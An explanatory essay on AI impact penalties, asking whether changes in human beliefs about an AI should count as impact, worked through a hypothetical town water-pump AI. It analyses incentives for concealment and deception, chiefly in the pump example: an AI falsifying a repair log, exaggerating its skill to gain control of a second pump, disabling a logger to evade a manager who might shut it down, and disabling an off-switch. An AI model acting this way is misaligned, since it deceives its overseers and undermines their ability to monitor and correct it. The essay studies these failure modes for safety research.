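# Should an AI count changes in human beliefs about itself as impact?

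## How an impact penalty works, and where beliefs about the AI enter

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI's score, and it grows the more the AI's actions change the world. The idea comes from AI safety research, where people have long worried that a capable system with a narrow goal will damage things its designers never thought to mention. The AI still has a task to do, but it loses points for disturbances, so it has a reason to prefer a method that disturbs the world less.

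The proposal leaves open what counts as a change, and one awkward case is change caused by people's beliefs about the AI. Residents who learn that an AI looks after their waterworks, what it did last night, or how good it is will act differently from residents who don't know about it. The designer has to decide whether the penalty should include those differences. Including them means the AI can improve its score by staying hidden, but leaving them out means it can try to change people's opinion of it without being penalized.

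Most of the technical work comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers studying agents built on language models have mostly looked for harmful actions during evaluation. The standard concepts therefore come from thought experiments and very small simulated worlds.

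### Penalising change instead of listing harms

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or scrape the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. An objective that mentions one feature of the surroundings in effect gives no weight to the others, so an agent pursuing it will accept a large disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because an office or a town already reflects what people want from it.

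One proposal is therefore to penalise change in general. *Low impact*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that this could be simpler than specifying every harm to avoid. The features of the world that matter to people form a long and value-laden list, and a list of forbidden harms fails once the AI can affect something that isn't on it. "Have few side effects" might instead have a short core that a system could learn with a manageable amount of training. It is uncertain how much simpler this would make the task. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who did much of the early work on such penalties, said on the podcast AXRP that a measure with no information about human preferences probably couldn't be useful.

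Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the objective as

U = u − μR

Here U is what the AI maximises overall, and u scores the task, such as painting cars or filtering messages. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper limit that the AI could get close to fairly easily, because otherwise it could accept a huge penalty for an even larger gain in u. R is the penalty, which has no limit. The number μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task score. If μ is very large, the AI does nothing, and if μ is zero, the penalty disappears.

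*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a formula of the same form and gives two examples. With a sensible exchange rate between reward and penalty, the formula handles both without a specific rule for either. A robot that could save a little time by walking through a vase goes round it, because the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

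That leaves R itself. A review by Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, divides the problem into a default world to compare with, a measure of distance from it, and a model with which the AI predicts what its actions will do. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's versions works like this. Describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Call a full set of their values V. Write X for the event that the AI comes on and ¬X for the event that it stays off. Then

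R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all possible sets of values. R is small if every coarse description of the world is about as likely with the AI as without it. The AI estimates both probabilities itself, and because they are forecasts, effects that it could not foresee drop out. If it makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then tips a very close election, the result is large but the AI could not have predicted it from the breakfast, and it should not count as high impact.

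Other measures are based on options instead of quantities. Relative reachability, from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states of the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much the agent has changed its own ability to pursue a set of other goals.

### Compared with what?

The default world in such a comparison is the baseline. The obvious choice is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began, but this fails wherever things change by themselves. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli pointed out in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that it can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. Worse, it gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. In a toy restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer,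 who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that must keep the world near its starting state has a motive to push the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, which means departing from the default course of events for some purpose other than the task.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later gave a formal test for whether a side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They remove the task reward, so that only the side-effect term remains. If some policy then scores better than the baseline policy (usually doing nothing), the term creates that incentive.

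The inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the present with the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalised for letting it happen. But this baseline can encourage *offsetting*, which is extra action that cancels the measured effects of earlier action, including effects that people wanted. Suppose a vase is travelling along a conveyor belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent is penalised at every step because the vase is intact. The agent therefore scores highest by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting it back on the belt.

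Turner and colleagues responded with the stepwise inaction baseline. At every step, the agent compares its planned action with doing nothing at that one step, starting from the current state. The penalty for the rescue applies once, when the agent performs it, so the agent has no reason to undo it. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for these two reasons.

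The stepwise inaction baseline has trouble with delayed effects, though. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands the breakage has become part of the default. The usual remedy is a rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing for a while after acting and after not acting, then compares the two futures. Rollouts still fail in a case that Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open the wind will knock over a vase indoors. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. The plain inaction baseline does give it a reason, because closing the door brings the world closer to the one in which the agent stayed at home.

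So some offsetting is desirable. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) proposed that an agent should undo the steps it took to complete the task, such as opening the door, but not the task's intended result, such as rescuing the vase. They knew of no baseline that could distinguish between the two.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, or a car that stops steering on a motorway, can cause harm. For beliefs, it matters more whether the AI in the baseline is absent or just idle. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. Most later work uses a *null action*, which stands for doing nothing but is taken by an AI that is present and running. Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that these differ, because an agent's mere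 presence can influence its surroundings. An *existence effect* is an influence that comes from people learning that the AI exists or is running, whatever it does. Existence effects are part of R if the baseline is a world without the AI, but they cancel out if the baseline is an idle AI, because they then occur on both sides of the comparison.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use separate notation for the two cases. P_a describes how the world changes when the agent takes action a, and P_∅ describes how it changes when nobody deploys an agent. They use the agentless world as the line between benefit and harm in order to define catastrophe, and they do not propose a penalty. But their notation can be used to define existence effects precisely, as the difference between the world's course under P_∅ and its course under an agent that always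 takes the null action, minus the physical effects of the hardware being there and drawing power.

### Three things people may learn

Suppose a town asks an AI to repair its water pump. People may form three kinds of belief about the AI, and each can change what they do in a different way. They may learn that it exists and is running at the pumping station, and the town's mechanic may start looking for other work before the AI has touched anything. They may learn what it did, for instance that it replaced a worn bearing, and the station's manager may order a different make of bearing. They may also come to a view of how able or trustworthy it is, for instance that it can do a mechanic's job without supervision and that its reports are honest. The council may then hand it another pump, or a neighbouring town may buy the same system.

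Armstrong and Levinstein dealt with the first by hiding the AI. They suggested a sealed box, and its purpose was unusual. It was there to keep people from seeing that the AI was active, so that any visible impact would come from the AI's decisions and not from its "mere existence". (Their agentless world is not quite free of beliefs about the AI either. Builders who find that their machine hasn't started will wonder why, and will probably try again.)

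The box does not help once the AI has visibly done something. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that the mere fact that it acted might be reported and discussed, and might then affect the development of AI, economic policy, and even philosophy. In that case there may be no safe setting of μ, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. In an early blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had already encountered something close to the third kind of learning: the long-term social consequences of showing that such AIs work. He set these consequences aside by assumption and admitted that the point was tricky. He expected the difficulty to be worst for the first few runs, since one more run changes little once such systems are in general use.

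### Two routes from the AI to the world

An AI's action can affect the world directly, as when it fits the new bearing, the pump turns and the pressure in the mains rises. It can also affect the world through belief, when people hear about the repair, revise their opinion of the AI, and then do something they would not otherwise have done. Any effect of the AI that passes through what people believe about it is a *belief-mediated effect*. An existence effect also passes through belief, but it starts with the AI's presence rather than any particular action. Beliefs can also affect the AI, because trust brings access and further work, which may raise its task score.

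Beliefs about the AI differ from beliefs about the results of its work. Residents who see water in the taps and fill their paddling pools are acting on a belief about the water. Arbital gives a similar example, in which an AI is told to paint every car pink. Its designers want owners to notice the new colour, and they don't want the AI to interfere with anybody's eyesight to prevent it. But exempting everything that follows from the finished task would allow too much, since the paint might consist of tiny self-copying machines. Arbital finds no easy rule that allows the owners' surprise and blocks the machines without bringing human values back in. Effects that come about through beliefs raise the same difficulty, because a neighbouring town's purchase follows from a successful repair about as naturally as the owners' surprise follows from the paint.

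The choice of baseline also affects how the penalty treats beliefs, with some uncomfortable results. Under the starting-state baseline, the AI would be penalized for any shift in its reputation, even one caused by a scandal over another company's product, giving it a motive to interfere with the news. Under the inaction baseline, it would be penalized for a good opinion earned by the repair for as long as that opinion lasted, giving it a motive for offsetting. Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting as an agent covering up its tracks. If the penalty included beliefs, the AI could do this literally through *concealment*, keeping people from learning what it is or did so that they do not react.

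Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise baseline partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans. But human responses are nearly always delayed, so the penalty would miss most of them without rollouts, and even with rollouts it would catch only those within the horizon. In their experiments, the planning agents modelled the future as far as the ninth time step, which is far too short a horizon to include a town council's decision next spring. As with the open door, once an AI has left people with an inflated idea of its skill, that idea becomes part of the next step's baseline, and the penalty gives the AI no reason to correct it.

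### What the designer has to decide

The designer of an impact penalty has to decide whether to measure beliefs themselves. Alongside the air pressure in Dhaka, the list of variables could include the share of residents who call the AI reliable. The AI would then be penalised for changing people's minds even if nobody acted on the change. Researchers already treat some changes of mind as side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), gives the example of content recommenders that radicalise their users, though presumably the users' changed beliefs are not about the recommender. Armstrong and Levinstein's method gives a reason to leave at least one belief off the list. They exclude variables too directly connected with whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption, because these would differ between the two worlds whatever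 the AI did. The residents' belief that the AI is running looks like a variable of that kind.

A designer must also decide whether effects downstream of belief count. When neighbouring towns buy the system, their budgets, staffing and pipework change. A penalty that compares whole worlds will count these changes even if beliefs are left off its list of variables. To exempt them, the designer needs a way to tell which changes came through belief and which came directly, and a plain measure of distance between two worlds does not provide one.

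The AI may also gain by steering people's beliefs, either by raising u or by lowering R. If exaggeration makes people trust the AI enough to give it a second pump, and the second pump raises its task score, then the AI gains by exaggerating. A penalty on the resulting effects counts against the exaggeration but doesn't remove that gain. As for R, Arbital warns that an AI which plans across several tasks may have an incentive to influence its programmers, so that they give it tasks with less impact or approve consequences that would otherwise count against it.

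These decisions are largely independent. A designer could leave opinions off the list, count the purchases they lead to, and still let the AI benefit from being trusted.

### The running example: a town's water pump

The town's pump has failed, and the AI at the station can respond in four ways. The numbers are invented. The baseline is the same AI standing idle, so doing nothing scores 0.

| What the AI does | Task score (u) | Direct effects | Belief-mediated effects |
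|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open repair | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Secret repair, with a falsified log | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Promoted repair | 12, of which 2 through residents' trust | 3 | 40 |

In the open repair, the AI fixes the pump and records what it did. The direct effects are small, just a few parts and an hour of odd pressure in the pipes. The belief-mediated effects are large because other towns hear about the repair and buy similar systems.

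In the secret repair, the AI works unseen and alters the log to suggest that the fault cleared by itself. Hiding the repair takes extra work and corrupts the station's records, which is why it gets a 5. The residents now hold a false belief about the pump, but their beliefs about the AI are the same as if it had done nothing, so the repair has no effects through those beliefs.

In the promoted repair, the AI fixes the pump and exaggerates its skill to win control of a second pump. The residents' trust is worth 2 points to the AI, and the publicity spreads further than news of an ordinary repair would.

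Both columns of effects are in the units of R, before μ converts them into points. They measure the size of each effect, whether good or bad, so the figure is still 30 even if the other towns are very pleased with what they bought.

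## The case for counting every change in belief

In the pump example, the open repair has direct effects of 2 and belief-mediated effects of 30. That proportion is plausible because a new bearing changes one machine, while news that an AI can maintain a waterworks by itself may change how a dozen towns hire, budget and build. Investors may also react to a new system long before it has done much work. A penalty that measured only the repair's direct effects would miss most of the difference the AI made.

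R covers only the reactions that the AI could foresee, and an AI that can foresee a reaction can also choose its actions to bring it about. This is a reply to the objection that the other towns make those changes and the AI doesn't.

Taking beliefs out of the penalty would leave the AI free to do that. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. The residents' opinion of the AI would be one of those other variables. At μ = 1, with belief-mediated effects exempt, the open repair scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the promoted repair scores 12 − 3 = 9, so the AI exaggerates its skill. A more capable system could do far more damage in the same way. Talking to people has almost no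 direct effects to penalize, so a persuasive enough AI could get them to build whatever would raise its task score.

Alex Turner, who devised attainable utility preservation in 2018, had encountered this dilemma. If a penalty covers people's responses to the agent, the agent has a reason to prevent those responses, but if the penalty excludes them, the agent has a reason to get people to cause effects it would be penalized for causing itself. Counting everything makes sense if an obstructive AI is less dangerous than one that can freely influence public opinion. It also means the designer doesn't have to distinguish honest influence from manipulation.

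### Measuring the difference the AI makes

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several versions of R, all of which count effects that pass through belief. One version uses billions of variables and takes the largest gap between P(V | X) and P(V | ¬X). It counts these effects even if no variable concerns opinions, because the other towns' purchases affect other variables on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted so many variables, of such different kinds, that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. They expected loopholes to become harder to find as the list grew, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. Exempting changes that came through belief would loosen many of those constraints together.

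The largest gap can miss reactions to news, though, because these are often small and widespread. Suppose that news of the AI raises the probability of each of a thousand independent events from 50% to 60%. Anyone who saw all thousand outcomes could tell almost for certain whether the news had come out, since about 600 of the events would happen with it and about 500 without it. But any particular set of a thousand outcomes is very improbable either way, so the largest gap between the two probabilities is practically zero. Adding up the gaps over all possible sets would fix this. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of the maximum, and a designer who wants to count beliefs would need one.

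Another of their measures depends on how much it matters to know whether the AI came on:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is one of a large collection of scoring rules for the future, which together should cover roughly everything people care about. S is any set of other facts about the world, and E is the expected score. Suppose one rule scores the future by the number of mechanics in work in the district, and the AI expects 40 if it stays off and 34 if it comes on. The difference on that rule is 6, whether the jobs went because of the new bearing or because of what employers had heard. The maximum also covers the case where S is empty, so an effect still counts when some other fact, such as a cut in the council's maintenance budget, would fully explain it. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude rules that give points directly for the AI being on or off. A resident's mere dislike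 of having an AI at the station would therefore not count, but anything the resident did about it would.

Their detectability measure goes furthest. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record of any kind probably had very little impact, and Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same thought to an AI. Imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at the world fifty years later and tries to work out whether the AI ever ran. With all the evidence, such a reasoner might always succeed, so the measure depends on how much evidence it takes. Reveal a random fraction ρ (the Greek letter rho) of the facts, and increase it until the expected ratio between the two probabilities passes ten to one. If a tiny fraction is enough, the AI has left traces everywhere. (The penalty therefore has to rise as ρ falls, for example by using 1 − ρ.)

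This measure counts even beliefs that nobody acts on, because the facts that the reasoner may see include people's memories, as well as council minutes and newspaper archives. The trouble with counting such beliefs is that, other things being equal, the AI scores better under this measure when fewer people remember it.

### When no setting of μ is safe

A penalty this broad may deter the AI from doing anything useful. The obvious way to set μ is to start so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI starts work. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe because the designer might make a million harmless reductions and then, with the next one, skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice, because the AI may know of long-term effects that nobody else foresees.

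There may also be no useful range, as Armstrong and Levinstein conceded for an AI whose actions become news. The pump example shows how that can happen.

The AI could also make a reckless repair by running the pump far above its rated pressure. This would serve more houses and is worth 18, but it would burst old pipes across the town, for direct effects of 25. The news would spread as it does after the open repair, for another 30. If hiding is impossible, the secret repair is no longer an option. The open repair scores 10 − 32μ and the reckless repair 18 − 55μ.

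| μ | Nothing | Open repair | Reckless repair | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | −2.80 | −4.00 | Nothing |
| 0.33 | 0 | −0.56 | −0.15 | Nothing |
| 0.32 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.40 | Reckless repair |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.50 | Reckless repair |

The open repair beats doing nothing only if μ is below about 0.31, and it beats the reckless repair only if μ is above about 0.35. No number meets both conditions. As the designer turns μ down, the AI does nothing until μ reaches about 0.33, and then it goes straight to the reckless repair. (The promoted repair doesn't come first at any setting.)

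Both repairs have the same belief-mediated effect of 30, so counting it doesn't change the choice between them. The open repair beats the reckless one when μ is above 0.35, whether or not the penalty includes beliefs. But counting the 30 makes both repairs look worse compared with inaction. Without it, and leaving the promoted repair aside, the designer could pick any μ between 0.35 and 5. With these figures, no usable value of μ remains once the shared effect exceeds 26.75.

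Someone who favours counting everything could reasonably accept an idle AI as a safe failure if the designer stopped there. But a designer who needed a working pump would probably keep lowering μ, and the first repair the AI made would be the reckless one.

Lindner and colleagues point out that the pull towards inaction grows as an agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions. They advise against limiting its foresight, since it needs that foresight to avoid side effects. At μ = 1, an AI unable to foresee any reaction to its work would carry out the open repair, while a more capable one would do nothing.

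*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This could help a designer who doesn't know the right weight. In the example, though, no weight selects the open repair, so the designer would have to change what the penalty measures. (The method allows for that too, since it accepts other scoring functions in place of AUP's.)

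### Counting reactions through what the agent can attain

AUP, which tracks the agent's own ability to pursue other goals, brings in human reactions by a different route. In the form that Naiff and Goel give, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each i is one of the other goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same figure if it did nothing at this step. The upper sum adds up the changes, counting gains as well as losses, and dividing by the lower sum turns the total into a proportion.

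The formula has no term for people, but they affect its result through the agent's forecasts. What the agent could achieve depends on what others let it do, and above all on whether they leave it running. Once somebody switches the agent off, it can achieve nothing, so every Q falls to zero.

Turner worked through a small example with an early version of the penalty that averaged the changes. An agent stands in the leftmost of three squares, its other goals are to be in each of the squares, and it expects with 95% probability that a human will switch it off. If it disables the switch, its prospects of achieving each goal rise by 0.95 compared with doing nothing, so the penalty is 0.95. Turner then divided this by a unit of impact, which is the penalty for a trivial reference action such as making one paperclip. He set the unit at 0.5 here, so the scaled penalty is 1.9. That is more than the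 task can be worth, which is at most 1, and doing nothing carries no penalty, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

The same mechanism makes people's opinion of the agent matter to it. Turner proposed that designers commit in advance to leaving the agent on for a set period unless they see it behave badly. (He also allowed for a failsafe signal from the agent.) The agent then expects to keep running if it does nothing, and the main threat to its prospects is disapproval. Suppose the reckless repair would create a 40% chance of the council shutting the agent down. Every other goal would become 40% less attainable, and the agent would be penalized for that even if none of those goals concerned pipes or residents. Turner expected this to give the agent a strong incentive to seek approval, and with it a limited awareness of human values that nobody had programmed in.

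Without the commitment, the incentive could discourage good repairs. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so if the council had been planning to retire the AI, a repair good enough to change its mind would count as impact. One early critic also worried that almost any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, in which case the agent would never do anything useful. Turner replied that this might be true, and didn't know whether it would be too restrictive.

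He also conceded a more serious point, that such an agent might still have small, bad impacts, but only if it was "practically sure we won't find out". The approval incentive works through people's reactions, and people don't react to a misdeed they never discover.

AUP also counts less than Armstrong and Levinstein's measures. It counts a neighbouring town's purchase of the same system only if the purchase changes what this AI can attain. Naiff and Goel note that an agent can get round a limit on its own power by creating another agent that it doesn't control, or by convincing a human to act for it. A comparison of whole worlds doesn't have that weakness, because it counts a change no matter who makes it.

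### Hiding lowers the penalty

The main objection to counting beliefs is that it rewards concealment. With the secret repair back among the original options and μ set at 1, doing nothing scores 0, the open repair 10 − 32 = −22, the secret repair 10 − 5 = 5, and the promoted repair 12 − 43 = −31. The secret repair scores highest, so the AI repairs the pump unseen and falsifies the log.

Changing μ doesn't help. The open and secret repairs are both worth 10, but the secret one has the smaller measured impact, so it scores better at every positive μ. Raising μ to make the AI more careful only widens the gap, and above μ = 2 the AI does no work at all.

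In 2016, Taylor and colleagues imagined an AI under an impact penalty that used every resource it had to keep bystanders from noticing it as it went about its daily tasks. In a similar example, an AI that builds a house for its operator can lower its measured impact by keeping the operator out, since living there might affect the operator's career and the local economy.

They discussed the unnoticed AI as a case of a system trying too hard, and proposed research into systems that settle for doing well enough. That would probably help if concealment required an elaborate scheme. But in the pump example, concealment requires only a quiet hour and a false log entry, and it improves the score by 27 points.

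Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a general condition for penalties that a monitor triggers during training. Concealed misbehaviour earns more reward than open misbehaviour whenever the penalty it avoids is larger than the reward lost by hiding. The secret repair easily meets a condition of the same form, because hiding adds 3 to the direct effects and removes 30 from the belief-mediated ones.

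*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a case similar to the falsified log. An agent has to install software, and it can run the command in a form that hides error messages. If the installation then fails, the human judging the agent sees no error message and will probably conclude that it never tried, which counts as better than failing. Training on such judgements can therefore favour the command that hides errors. The agent gains because its reward depends on what a human believes, whereas the AI at the pumping station gains because its penalty does.

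Counting beliefs does provide some deterrence of its own, because the penalty also covers the scandal if the truth comes out. Suppose discovery of the falsified log would have belief-mediated effects of 90. If the probability of discovery is p, the secret repair scores 5 − 90p at μ = 1. It beats doing nothing only if p is below about 5.6%, so the AI would have to be more than 94% sure of escaping discovery, which is close to Turner's "practically sure". The deterrent therefore weakens as the AI gets better at hiding what it did.

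### Intent verification

Turner listed concealment among the tricks that could defeat AUP, and he proposed a test to catch them, which he called intent verification. An agent working on its task should take only actions that help with the task, so an action that only lowers the penalty ought to stand out.

The test goes through the agent's plan one very small action at a time:

1. Work out how well the agent could do on the task alone, ignoring the penalty, over the rest of the planning period if it took this action now.
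2. Work out the same figure for doing nothing at this step.
3. If the action doesn't give a strictly higher figure, add 1.01 to the penalty.

Task scores in Turner's scheme run from 0 to 1, and inaction carries no penalty. A plan with even one failing action therefore always does worse than doing nothing, so the agent won't choose it.

Suppose the AI's task is to get the pump running as soon as possible, and the station's equipment writes the log automatically. The urgency matters because, as Turner agreed, the test would make the agent wait until the last possible moment in a fully predictable world, where it loses nothing by waiting. Taking out the old bearing, fitting the new one and restarting the pump all pass the test, because each brings the water back sooner than a pause would. Falsifying the log afterwards fails, because the pump is already running and the change can't improve the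 task score. The AI therefore has to drop any plan that includes it.

Counting every change in belief also discourages some actions that people would want. If the AI has to write the log itself, it leaves the page blank, because an honest entry does nothing for the pump either. For the same reason, it would not post a notice warning residents that the water will be off for an hour. Designers could deal with this by making records automatic or including them in the task.

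The case is harder when hiding helps with the task. Suppose the AI has to keep the pump running all year, and the log goes straight to a manager who might switch the AI off after reading about an unauthorised repair. Disabling the logger first now improves the AI's prospects on its task, so disabling it passes the test. AUP may still penalise this, because an AI that nobody can monitor could probably attain more on other goals too. But if the logger records only work on the pump, that change may be small. Once the logger is off, the repair provokes no reaction, so AUP adds no penalty for a reaction. The test can therefore miss concealment that protects the task from people who would object to it, even though they have the most reason to want to know in those cases.

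The test can also miss an AI that is merely discreet, because it compares each action with doing nothing, never with a more open way of doing the same job. An AI that waits until the station is empty and then works quickly passes at every step.

Armstrong objected that the test might not distinguish careful plans from evasive ones. A careful plan sacrifices some performance on the task, as when a coffee-making robot avoids crushing a baby, so when broken into small enough steps, it will include some that set the task back. Turner answered that some second-best actions are still better than doing nothing, but he left open how far this holds.

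*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines an AUP-style impact term with separate terms for truthfulness and for keeping the off-switch usable, and gives all of them priority over the task. The designer therefore doesn't have to rely on the impact penalty to stop the AI from falsifying a log. The AI might also have to volunteer that it had mended the pump, depending on how demanding the duty of truthfulness is.

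Turner now doubts parts of his own framework. He considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as the goal that a trained system will pursue. In his view, reward often acts more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system. In 2024, he wrote that the low-impact work had not yet mattered for general AI, and that the worry about a robot breaking vases to clean a floor faster now seemed quaint. He thought AUP might still help train language-model agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, but added that just asking them to might be enough.

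If Turner is right about reward, we can't infer what a trained AI would do from the scores in the pump example. A penalty on human reactions would still give secret repairs a better score than open ones, and training would tend to strengthen whatever had produced the better score. But training could strengthen a habit of secret repairs only if the AI had tried one during training, or had done something similar enough for the habit to carry over.

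## The case for leaving people's awareness of the AI out

A town that asks for a pump repair wants people to find out about it. Residents who know the water is back can stop queuing at the standpipe, and a manager who has read the log can cancel the contractor. People learn about both the pump and the AI from the same log entry. If the penalty counts what they do with that information, it penalizes the AI for part of what the town asked for.

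Arbital's example of the pink cars supports the same conclusion. An owner who finds their car painted pink will gasp and ask what happened, and Arbital classes this as a minor effect that shouldn't count against the AI. Some people think a powerful AI should keep its own existence quiet, but even then, according to Arbital, there is little reason to want the painted cars to go unnoticed or to treat people's noticing as extraneous impact.

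Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, includes an AI that changes a car's colour in his list of test cases for impact penalties. The owner sees the car and writes about it online, which changes the contents of many computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The AI could avoid this by tricking the owner into not realising that the colour has changed, but Filan doesn't want it to. He thinks a penalty fails if it leads the AI to finish the task and otherwise keep the world as close as possible to how it began, or to how it would be if the AI had never been active.

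The problem gets worse as tasks get more useful. A cure for cancer would cut hospitals' income and raise the world's population, so an AI that had to cure cancer with as little measured change as possible might kill enough people to keep annual deaths unchanged. The house-building AI that Taylor and colleagues imagined keeps the operator out of the new house for a similar reason. Filan raised a subtler version with Krakovna on AXRP, in which an AI could produce an invention that technically meets the request but that nobody can use.

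It is also odd to penalize belief change when the world itself has changed. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) notes that where everything is in plain view, a robot that breaks a vase also causes everyone to know that it is broken. Penalizing both the breakage and the change in belief would count much the same event twice. The paper also warns that keeping a person's beliefs stable may be undesirable if the world is changing. Residents who still think the pump is broken after a secret repair have not changed their belief, but it is now false. A penalty on belief change gives the AI a better score for leaving them misinformed.

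Leaving awareness out removes the reward for concealment in the pump example. At μ = 1, the open repair scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the secret repair scores 10 − 5 = 5. For any positive μ, falsifying the log now only adds to the penalty.

### Ways to exclude awareness

If the designer only removed people's opinions of the AI from the list of variables, the penalty would still count the consequences of those opinions. To exclude the consequences too, the designer has to change the comparison or hide something from the people who might react.

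Taylor and colleagues proposed exempting *follow-on effects*, which are the effects caused by achieving the goal. They suggested identifying them with causal counterfactuals, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised as a way to work out what would have happened if one thing had been different. In the pump example, the AI could take its causal model of the town, hold its other actions fixed, and change only whether the pump ends up working. Anything that differs as a result is a follow-on effect, and the AI is not penalised for it.

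This exempts the residents' relief and the reputation the AI earns because the water came back. It therefore removes from the penalty much of what people learn about what the AI did and how able it is, but not the effects of their learning that the AI exists. The mechanic who started looking for other work before the AI had touched anything wasn't reacting to a working pump, so that effect still counts (unless the baseline is an idle AI, where it cancels out). Opinions based on something other than the result also still count, such as those people form from seeing the AI cut through a locked gate to reach the pump.

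Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box addresses the existence effect instead. Armstrong's earlier blog post, *Reduced impact AI*, describes the box as a room that gives the AI privacy. The AI can move around and use tools, but after an hour the designers overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously, which should make it hard to tell whether the AI ever ran. People may still react to the news that such a machine exists, but they would do so whether or not it was turned on, so that reaction cancels out when the two cases are compared. The room removes only the belief that the AI is running. Once a useful result comes out, people can infer that the AI ran, what it did and how good it is.

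Armstrong's answer was to exempt the result. In his example, a comet is heading for Earth, and governments have built a laser on the Moon but need an AI to supply the coordinates. Saving the planet is bound to have a large impact, so the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message comes out:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

O is the message, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The laser hits the comet in both worlds, and people draw the same conclusions about who aimed it. Armstrong imagined that in the world where the AI stays off, the output wire is connected to a noisy gas that produces the right coordinates by chance. This is extremely unlikely, but the formula only concerns what would follow if it happened.

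Suppose the AI at the pumping station only sends repair instructions. A neighbouring council has a 60% chance of buying a similar system if it hears about the instructions, and a 10% chance otherwise. A penalty without O counts the 50-point difference. With O, it compares 60% with 60% and counts nothing. If the AI also secretly telephoned the councillors and raised the chance to 90%, the penalty with O would count the extra 30 points.

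Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with spotting a flaw in this. Someone who saw correct coordinates and knew that the usual switch had failed would suppose that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned on the AI, not that the gas had typed the coordinates. The formula would then compare two worlds in which the AI was running. Armstrong therefore specified that in the second world the gas itself had produced the message.

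This method can leave out all three kinds of belief if people get them only through the message. *Reduced impact AI* treats the message and the confirmation that the AI exists and performs well as two parts of the same output. What people learn in other ways still counts. One reader asked what would happen if people needed a second AI within 50 years. The reply was that if they ran it because they knew the first had worked, that knowledge would have to come entirely from the message. The drawback is that the method doesn't restrain the message itself, which Armstrong and Levinstein warn can still be very dangerous. A message full of lies about the AI's skill would also be exempt.

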